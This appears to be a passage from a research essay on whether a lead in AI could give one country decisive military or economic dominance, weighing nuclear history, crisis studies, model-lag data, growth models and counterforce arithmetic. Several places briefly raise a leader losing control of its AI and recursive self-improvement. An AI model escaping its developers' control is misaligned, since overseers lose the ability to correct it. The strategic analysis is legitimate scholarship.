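No other modern state has alone held a weapon as powerful as the atomic bomb, so these four years are the closest historical case to the lead the dominance doctrine describes.

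The monopoly began with very few weapons. According to declassified American figures, the United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until 1948 the bombs were hand-built versions of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and a team of about 39 people needed two days to assemble each. Only around 30 bombers could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They estimated the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and had kept fighting.

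What the United States wanted from the Soviet Union was considerable, and it got only some of it:

- It wanted free elections in Poland and the rest of Eastern Europe. By 1948 communist governments ran every country that the Soviet army had occupied there, apart from its zone of Austria.
- It wanted Soviet troops out of northern Iran. They left in May 1946, after American pressure and an Iranian promise of oil rights.
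- In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, under which it would give up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have stopped its own programme while the American monopoly continued.
- It wanted to stay in West Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the city's land routes. The United States and Britain supplied it by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade eleven months later.

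During the blockade the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry them. The threat may have discouraged the Soviet Union from shooting down transport aircraft. The bomb had not deterred Stalin from closing the roads, however, and the threat did not persuade him to reopen them at once. Signorino and Tarar (2006), who use the blockade as a case study, found that increasing many of the factors in deterrence can raise the chance of success up to a point and then lower it.

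By Fearon's reasoning, the United States had a strong motive for a preventive war. It knew that its advantage would shrink once the Soviet Union had a bomb, and Stalin could not credibly promise to stop building one. Some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, argued for attacking while the United States was ahead. But the arsenal was too small to guarantee victory, and the Soviet army could have retaliated by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also did not know where all the Soviet bomb facilities were, so stopping the Soviets from rebuilding them would probably have required occupying the country.

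Washington also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Finally, many Americans thought preventive war was immoral. President Truman said in 1950, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war."

The US nuclear monopoly shows that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon does not automatically lead to domination. It is weaker evidence about what a determined leader could do, because the United States hardly tried to dominate. It demobilised most of its army after 1945 and built bombs slowly at first. A more ruthless government might have built them faster and made explicit demands.

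The American advantage in destructive power was larger after the monopoly ended. In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 200. An American attack would have been far more devastating by then than in 1948, but the Soviet Union could have struck back with nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly and a large arsenal at different times. An AI leader would need the equivalent of both at once, and would have to know that the period when it had both was ending before it ended.

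### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists disagree about whether having more nuclear weapons than an opponent is useful. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) starts from brinkmanship, the idea that nuclear states in a crisis compete by raising the risk of a war that neither wants. Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal would lose less in such a war, so it can run more risk and its opponent is more likely to back down. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that states with the larger arsenal were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals than states with the smaller one.

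Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) used Sechser's data on threats and found that nuclear states' demands were no more likely to succeed than other states' demands, even after allowing for selection. Their 2017 book has similar results. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book from the Arms Control Association, reports that nuclear states' demands succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states' demands 32 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent for nuclear states whose targets had no nuclear weapons.

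*Standoffs*, a chapter of the book, explains why. Most demands are for something the challenger wants, such as a city or hostages, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Using one as a punishment would turn much of the world against the challenger. A state might accept that to save itself, but its survival is rarely at stake when it makes demands of others. In 1979 China's nuclear weapons did not get Vietnam out of Cambodia, and America's did not free the hostages in Tehran.

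The two sides are measuring different things:

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 entries for nuclear-armed states facing each other in crises | 210 threats, most of them by states without nuclear weapons |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear challengers against non-nuclear ones |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target complied with the demand |

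Kroenig takes his cases from a general list of international crises. *Standoffs* finds that about 85 per cent of the entries in that list involve no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The list records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other. Including such cases could make nuclear superiority look more useful than it is, because the United States, which had the larger arsenal for the first decades of the Cold War, was also richer and more active around the world.

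Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition of success has the opposite weakness: it excludes goals that a state achieved by force after its threat failed, and it omits what nuclear weapons achieve without an explicit demand. Few of their cases involve two nuclear-armed states, so their results are less informative about a contest between the United States and China.

Small coding decisions can matter a lot. Sechser treats the United States as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but one could also call the Soviet Union the challenger because it put them there. Kyle Beardsley raises this example in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. The roundtable also points out that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build them, and may also get into the hardest disputes.

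The same crisis shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of nuclear superiority. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but it also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the effect of superiority depended heavily on how they coded the cases and which statistical model they used, and concluded that the evidence did not establish a link between superiority and success. As their title indicates, they put more weight on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies disagree partly because nuclear crises do not all work the same way, so the answer depends on which crises a study samples.

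Kroenig could still be right that a larger arsenal gives a state some advantage against another nuclear power, but the evidence is too fragile to say how much. Even on the most favourable reading, the advantage falls far short of domination, and no state has ever used nuclear superiority to disarm a nuclear-armed rival or take control of it.

Downes and Glaser's argument in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) gives more support to those who expect AI to be decisive. They think both camps neglect selection. When states can see a crisis coming and avoid it, those that enter will be well matched, and nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. But a target surprised by a threat has had no chance to stay out, so a large advantage in nuclear capability should help the challenger. They find that nuclear threats succeed about 30 per cent of the time overall. If their distinction is right, ordinary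 crises are a poor guide to an AI lead that appeared suddenly, because rivals would already be in the contest when they discovered how far behind they were.

### Other biases in the record

Having few cases makes every estimate less certain but does not by itself bias it. There has been only one nuclear monopoly. Even if half of all such monopolies led to domination, there would be an even chance that a single one did not. With so few cases, it is also tempting to generalise from the memorable ones, which can make people expect too little from a lead (Vietnam) or too much (Pizarro).

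The bias from how outcomes are coded has a clearer direction, though it depends on the question. Arreguín-Toft's treatment of stalemates understates how often the stronger side wins wars. The larger error for questions about domination is that even a correct win rate overstates how often the winner could have dominated the loser, because most lists count a war as won when the enemy's army has lost.

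Technological leads have also usually gone to rich and well-organised states, so studies that don't fully separate the effects of technology from those of wealth and organisation overstate what a technological lead could do alone. Hariri and Wingender's adjustment removes only part of this bias, because it relies on the standard index of material power. The bias matters most when the leader is a company or a small country, because the United States and China already have most of the advantages that accompanied technological leads in the past.

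Extending the trend from wars at two to one or ten to one probably understates the effect of a lead much larger than any in the data, because the weaker side's chances can collapse once it can no longer hit back, as at Omdurman. It would overstate the effect if the weaker side kept one weapon that still worked, such as nuclear missiles that the leader's AI could not neutralise. A larger lead in everything else would then add little to what the leader could safely demand.

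## Turning an AI lead into a military lead

In early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download came from China and was about three months behind the best American model on sale. The military power a lead like this could produce depends mainly on how much the leader's AI speeds up weapons research and how long new weapons take to reach an army.

### How far ahead the leaders are

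Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses benchmark scores to measure how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary ones. For each major release, Raschka looked for the first day on which a proprietary model on public sale had an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

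Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. Closed models take about 5.5 months to double their task length, so a 1.74-fold increase takes them 4.4 months.

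Public benchmarks may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth.

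The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. But nobody outside the companies can see the whole gap, because they also have stronger unreleased models. If the leader kept its best model to itself for six months while its rival released everything at once, the real lead would be six months longer than the measured one. Three to nine months is a fair working range, and a year is quite possible.

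### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the centre has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, and projects the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

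This compares only two sites, but the gap between the chip makers is just as large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. China's shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need is easing, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

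For most of the past fifteen years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold each year. At that rate, a 25-fold gap in computing power would equal a lead of about two years. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must have found other ways to keep up, such as better methods, foreign chips and training on the outputs of American models.

Computing power also limits how many copies of an AI a country can run. If two countries had the same model and one had 14 times the computing power, that country could run 14 times as many copies as researchers. It would get less than 14 times the results, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. But it might still invent weapons faster, even though its AI was no better.

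### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on how AI affects research comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

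The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check it. The company evidently thinks secrecy protects part of its lead.

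Still, the result was higher than many forecasters expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI less than a year from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

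### Converting months into years of progress

Suppose the leader's AI lets it do weapons research *m* times as fast as before, and its rival gets equally good AI *L* years later. During those *L* years the leader makes *mL* years of ordinary progress, and the rival makes *L*. The gap between their designs is then

gap = *mL* − *L* = *L*(*m* − 1)

A lead of half a year at tenfold speed gives 0.5 × 9, or 4.5 years of ordinary progress.

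| AI lead | Research twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.3 years | 12 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 years | 25 years |
| 9 months | 9 months | 6.8 years | 37 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 18 years | 98 years |

The first column of results assumes that AI speeds up weapons research as much as METR thinks it has sped up research at Anthropic. Even then, an AI lead of a few months would give a military lead of only a few months.

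The larger numbers overstate the leader's advantage, because the rival also speeds up. Once the rival can work ten times as fast, it covers 4.5 years of ordinary progress in 0.45 years, so it catches up to where the leader was in about five months. The leader will have moved on by then, and the gap stays at 4.5 years of ordinary progress as long as both work at tenfold speed. But the rival has its own version of each new design only about five months after the leader does.

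The gap therefore depends on how fast both sides are doing research. If the leader went from ten times the ordinary speed to a hundred times, and the rival followed half a year later, the gap would grow to 49.5 years. It would shrink to half a year or less if both ran out of easy discoveries and slowed to the ordinary pace. A leader whose advantage comes from speed therefore has to use that advantage before research slows.

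### From a design to an army

Weapons research includes a lot that AI can't easily speed up. Engineers have to build prototypes, fire them, see what breaks and try again. If AI makes the thinking *m* times as fast and thinking takes up a share *s* of the work, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

If half of a project's work is thinking and AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. A six-month lead is then worth about five months of ordinary progress rather than 4.5 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed. But better simulations could replace some of the physical tests, and a country could test thousands of cheap drones at once. *s* might therefore be much higher for drones than for submarines.

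The American P-51 Mustang shows how little of the delay may come from design. Britain ordered it in the spring of 1940 and the prototype flew that October, but Mustangs first escorted bombers to Berlin in March 1944. An instant design would have saved about six months of those four years, though part of the delay came from a change of engine, which a better designer might have made sooner. Peacetime projects can take much longer. The United States chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI could help a lot with software, which caused some of the F-35's worst delays.

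If both countries take equally long to field new weapons, the delay postpones the leader's advantage but does not shrink it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in weapon design, and each country needs three years to turn a design into enough weapons and train troops to use them. The leader's army starts to improve after three years and the rival's after three and a half. The gap in fielded weapons eventually becomes as large as the gap in designs. But during the first three years, the rival can watch the tests and prepare countermeasures, or attack before the new weapons arrive.

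A leader can lose its advantage if its rival builds weapons faster. If the leader has a half-year head start but needs three years to build its weapons, a rival that needs two and a half years will field its own at the same time. This is a serious possibility for the United States, because China manufactures nearly twice as much and builds far more ships.

Fact
ory capacity also limits how much of its army the leader can re-equip. If it can replace a fifth of its equipment each year, it will re-equip a tenth of its forces in six months as the only producer. It could build more factories, but that takes time too. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), collects estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. AI-controlled robots might eventually build them much faster, but a country would first need to make the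 robots.

Software is the main exception. An air force could load a better targeting program onto existing drones overnight, and a state could use a new hacking technique as soon as its AI found one. A lead of a few months is therefore much more likely to matter in cyberattack, intelligence and the control of existing weapons than in tanks, ships or missile defences. Even there, commanders would want to test a new system before using it in a war, particularly if they doubted they could control it.

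### Will leads stay the same length?

Kokotajlo's 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* made a more general case than the 2020 argument about the conquistadors. It argued that one project might dominate even if AI improved gradually, without the sudden leap that many people thought necessary, because a lead of the usual number of months contains many more inventions when technology advances quickly. The conversion formula uses the same reasoning. But Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the original argument had made a big mistake.

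The argument's weakest step is the assumption that a lead will still last as many months when everything else speeds up. AI can help a rival copy as well as help the leader invent. If both happen ten times as fast, a lead that used to last six months lasts 18 days. The leader makes only about six months of ordinary progress in that time, so the gap is no larger than before.

How much a lead shrinks depends on why the follower is behind. AI can help a follower that lacks ideas discover them itself or work them out from what the leader has published or sold. A follower that lacks chips has to build factories, which AI speeds up much less. America's lead in computing power should therefore last longer than its lead in methods.

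Theft can close either sort of technical gap faster than research can. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. The Soviets still needed four years, mainly because they had to produce the plutonium. The weights of an AI model are a file, so a thief with enough chips could run a stolen copy at once, and it would work as well as the original.

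Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Parekh says distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented abroad kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before those measures could have had much effect, so later models will be a better test of them. Smuggling alone would not close the gap in chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia.

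#### Why weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become much harder to copy. They compare Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had similar ships in service within about four years. Chinese hackers took large amounts of data on American fighters, but China struggled for years to make a good enough engine for its own. A modern fighter has so many parts that affect each other that its makers rely on know-how missing from the drawings, and an imitator has to learn it by making the same mistakes.

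Their argument implies that a lead in AI-designed weapons might last longer than a lead in AI itself. But the know-how that an imitator lacks is largely in the heads of experienced engineers, and an AI as good as those engineers could supply some of it. A rival with nearly equal AI should therefore be better at copying weapons than China was in the 2000s, although it would still have to learn some things by building and testing.

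#### Who adopts a weapon best

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains why armed forces take up a known innovation at different speeds. An innovation is harder to adopt the more each item costs and the more the organisation has to change. Established powers do well when an innovation is expensive but fits their existing habits. When it requires new kinds of units, careers and doctrine, the most powerful armed forces may adopt it slowly because they have the most invested in the old way. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required large organisational changes, and for decades only a handful of navies could use them well.

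The country that invents a military technology can therefore lose to one that uses it better. Britain first used tanks in 1916 and France in 1917, but Germany used them much better in 1940. Military AI could follow this pattern. Training the best model costs billions of dollars, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and an army may have to reorganize around machines that make decisions. A rival whose AI is six months behind could gain more from AI than a leader whose generals refuse to give up crewed aircraft.

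#### What could widen the gap

Other forces could make leads grow. If AI does most of the research, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, and a leader with more chips can also run more AI researchers. A leader that stopped selling its best models would deprive rivals of answers to train their own models on, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips. It might also sabotage a rival's data centres. The METR estimate gives some support to the idea that the country with the best AI improves it fastest, since including other companies' models lowers the speed-up from 2 to 1.4. That could be because Anthropic accelerated more than its competitors, although differences between the benchmarks could also explain it.

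### Could AI supply the skill?

Better weapons have added little against armies that know how to hide, spread out and work together, as Biddle's theory predicts. An AI that could plan and coordinate well might give its owner these skills as well as better weapons.

AI could clearly do some of a military headquarters' work. A large headquarters employs hundreds of officers to write orders, track supplies and check that units won't get in each other's way. Software could do this in minutes, and might also flag that a unit has not posted sentries. But AI advice would help only if soldiers and their officers acted on it. In 1991, the Republican Guard's crews did not dig in their tanks properly and their officers did not make sure that they did, although military manuals had included this instruction for decades.

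Machines that did the fighting would avoid this problem. An army takes years to train thousands of junior officers, and it loses their experience when they leave or die. Once one drone's software has learned a tactic, every other drone can have it by the next day. Machines also don't desert. A dictator who would never trust thousands of captains to make their own decisions might trust software instead, though whoever controlled the software could stage a coup. AI might therefore help badly run or repressive armies more than good ones.

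A lead in AI might be less valuable if AI that was six months out of date could prevent a rival's worst military mistakes, because better weapons add little against an army that avoids them. The leader's planning would improve too, but a well-run Western army has fewer gross errors to correct.

On the other hand, AI much better than the rival's might find tactics no human would think of, as game-playing programs have done in chess and Go. Those programs practised on the exact game, but nobody can simulate war exactly, which is partly why forecasts of American losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so far off. An AI trained in a flawed simulation would learn to exploit the simulation's flaws. A few weeks of real fighting could correct many of those flaws, which would favour whichever side was already at war.

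### RAND's model of runaway growth

A lead in AI could also become a military lead indirectly, by making one country so rich that its rivals could not compete. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma builds a model of when this would happen. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*T*), how widely they use it (*D*) and how much hardware they have (*H*). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0.7 means a ratio of about two to one. Leaving out a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months, and with simpler symbols than RAND's, the equations are:

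d*T*/d*t* = *sT* + *lD*

d*D*/d*t* = *qT* − *dD* − (a penalty if *D* is larger than *H*)

d*H*/d*t* = *iY* − *hH*

*Y* is the gap in income per head, which grows with *T*, *D* and the amount of capital each bloc has. The equations form a loop in which better AI spreads more widely (*q*), wider use produces data that improve the AI (*l*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*i*), which allows still wider use. When use exceeds what the hardware can support, only the supported use improves the AI. The terms with *d* and *h* narrow the gap between the two blocs, because followers imitate and invest.

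The most important number is *s*, the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. At −0.14 the gap would halve every five years as knowledge spread. A positive *s* means that better AI builds better AI faster than knowledge leaks out, and at 0.5 the logarithm of the gap doubles about every 17 months. With plenty of hardware, the two blocs converge only if *s* is smaller than *d* and

−*sd* > *lq*

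Since *d*, *l* and *q* can't be negative, a positive *s* always breaks this condition. The corresponding condition for a hardware shortage fails in the same way across the values Sytsma uses.

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The blocs converged in about 20 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs had a positive *s*.

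Those results depend heavily on the range for *s*, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. Positive values make up 0.50 of that 0.80, or 62.5 per cent. Most runs therefore had self-reinforcing AI progress, and so divergence, built in from the start. Splitting the results by the sign of *s* makes this clearer:

| | *s* above zero | *s* below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
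| Runs in which the blocs converged | 0 | about 840 (56%) |
| Runs with a hundredfold gap | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |

A reader who puts the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 20 per cent, instead of 62.5 per cent, should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 per cent of cases instead of half. The model shows what follows from each assumption about *s*, but it provides no evidence about which assumption is true.

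The top of the range also rests on a questionable step. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of this matters for the quality of a country's AI and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. Software has been improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, so the result is

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

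which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. But this calculation gives a steady amount added to *T* each year, while the model multiplies it by *T*. The two are the same only when *T* is 1, a ratio of 2.7 to one. Beyond that point, the model makes the leader pull away faster and faster, which the calculation does not justify.

In the model, a hundredfold gap can also arise without self-reinforcing AI. In 80 of the 82 such cases, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and earn more income. These gaps developed more slowly and were easier to prevent. When the follower responded to a five-to-one income gap with a strong package of countermeasures, including measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth, it avoided a hundredfold gap 93 per cent of the time. The same package worked 12 per cent of the time when *s* was positive.

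Even when *s* was positive, hundredfold gaps took about ten years on average to appear. In runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance does not imply an ability to coerce anyone. The model leaves out both alliances and war, and a follower might choose war while it still had a chance of winning.

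### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought uses a simpler argument to reach a similar conclusion, that one country could become dominant through economic growth alone. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a bigger economy can build more workers and researchers, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. A country that is ahead would then grow faster than the ones behind it.

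The simplest example is an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size:

d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*²

Suppose the leader starts with an output of $30 trillion and its rival with $20 trillion, close to the American and Chinese figures. In this equation output becomes infinite after a finite time, which can't happen in reality, but the period before that point shows how the ratio of the leader's output to its rival's grows.

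| Share of the time until the leader's output would become infinite | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 90% | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The rival follows the same path as the leader, with a fixed delay. It reaches 30 at the halfway point and would reach 60 as the leader's output became infinite. Because growth keeps speeding up, the constant delay produces an ever larger gap in size, as with weapons designs. The rival would start to catch up when the leader ran short of land, energy or raw materials and slowed down, unless the leader had already disarmed it or taken the resources it needed.

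Unlike RAND's model, this argument does not depend on a loop that widens the technology gap. It holds only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough and the leader is larger than the economies it is competing with. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely and shared their technology, they could act as one economy with an output of more than 80, and by the same equation they would pull away from the United States. An American lead in AI could outweigh that difference in size only if the other countries took a long time to get AI nearly as good.

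## Judging three sizes of AI lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* has five main premises:

1. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would get through decades of military research in a few years.
2. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive, as the Gulf War showed.
3. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would therefore be decisive, and a lead of months might be if AI improved fast enough.
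4. The leader's technology would also defeat nuclear deterrence.
5. Automated labour would make the leader's economy grow by tens of per cent a year, so it could outbuild everyone too.

The record only partly supports the second premise. With a lead of that size, the Coalition crushed an Iraqi army that left its tanks in plain view, but in the simulations a competent army with the same outdated equipment destroyed most of the attackers. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the Coalition aimed to free Kuwait, a much smaller goal than controlling Iraq.

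The third premise also depends on getting new weapons to the army quickly. A lead of months could therefore be decisive only through weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking or, in Aschenbrenner's other example, a few drones that threaten the other side's leaders. Even then, the fourth premise would also have to be true.

The fifth premise takes years to matter. If two economies start at the same size and the leader's grows by 30 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 3 per cent, the leader's is twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. A two-year lead in AI would end before the leader's economy was twice the size of its rival's.

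### Why being one step ahead may not be enough

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage, a sudden leap in military power and the defeat of nuclear deterrents. They also describe a dilemma for the leader. If spies can steal its work, its rivals will keep up, and if they can't, its rivals have a reason to use force before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman grant both conditions and argue that racing would still be a mistake.

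Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the leap itself, since they think a leader may need to be many levels of capability ahead. They also think theft makes it hard to get that far ahead. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can stop the best-resourced states.

They measure a lead in levels, but the dispute is usually about months. A six-month lead is one level if each level takes six months, but 26 levels if each takes a week. A fast enough explosion in AI capability could therefore produce the gap they think a leader needs. They reply that such an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

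The advantage could also disappear for a more ordinary reason, which is that the AI isn't useful enough. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, still has to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. The report lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. Economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities could strengthen the leader, but loss of control and political upheaval could easily weaken it.

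The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that intelligence can remove the risks of war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940. It succeeded brilliantly, but the French and British could have cut it off if they had understood it sooner. An AGI might have found the same plan, but carrying it out would still have been a gamble.

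### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for any claim about domination, because a nuclear-armed state that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn deterrence too, and only a monopoly of this kind would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

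To get a strategic monopoly by force, the leader would have to destroy its rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down. Suppose the rival has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly China's number in 2025. If the leader destroyed 99 per cent of them on the ground and had a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each of the remaining six, there would still be a 47 per cent chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.9⁶). To cut that to 1 per cent, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance of intercepting each one. Aschenbrenner mentions the defence of Israel in April 2024, which stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian drones and missiles. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but the same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through.

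A reckless leader might not wait for such good odds. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state strikes first if its gain from success, *V*, is large enough compared with the damage from retaliation, *D*. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, and with *π* as the chance of success, the threshold is

*V* = (1 − *π*)*D* / *π*

With a 90 per cent chance of success, the state strikes if it values domination at more than a ninth of the damage it would suffer from retaliation. Real leaders have been far more cautious, but nothing guarantees that they always will be.

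#### Submarines

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes the most detailed case that AI could break deterrence. Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar satellites that detect their wakes and lasers that reach 200 metres below the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have worked on technology and national security, doubt this would work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they say that the attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks most radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A defender could also play submarine sounds underwater as decoys. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine.

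According to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". That could change during a submarine's working life. A paper on international security published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. When the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also warns that strategic systems usually take a very long time to modify.

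#### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than analysts can examine. It would only have to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough for the attacker to bombard with nuclear weapons.

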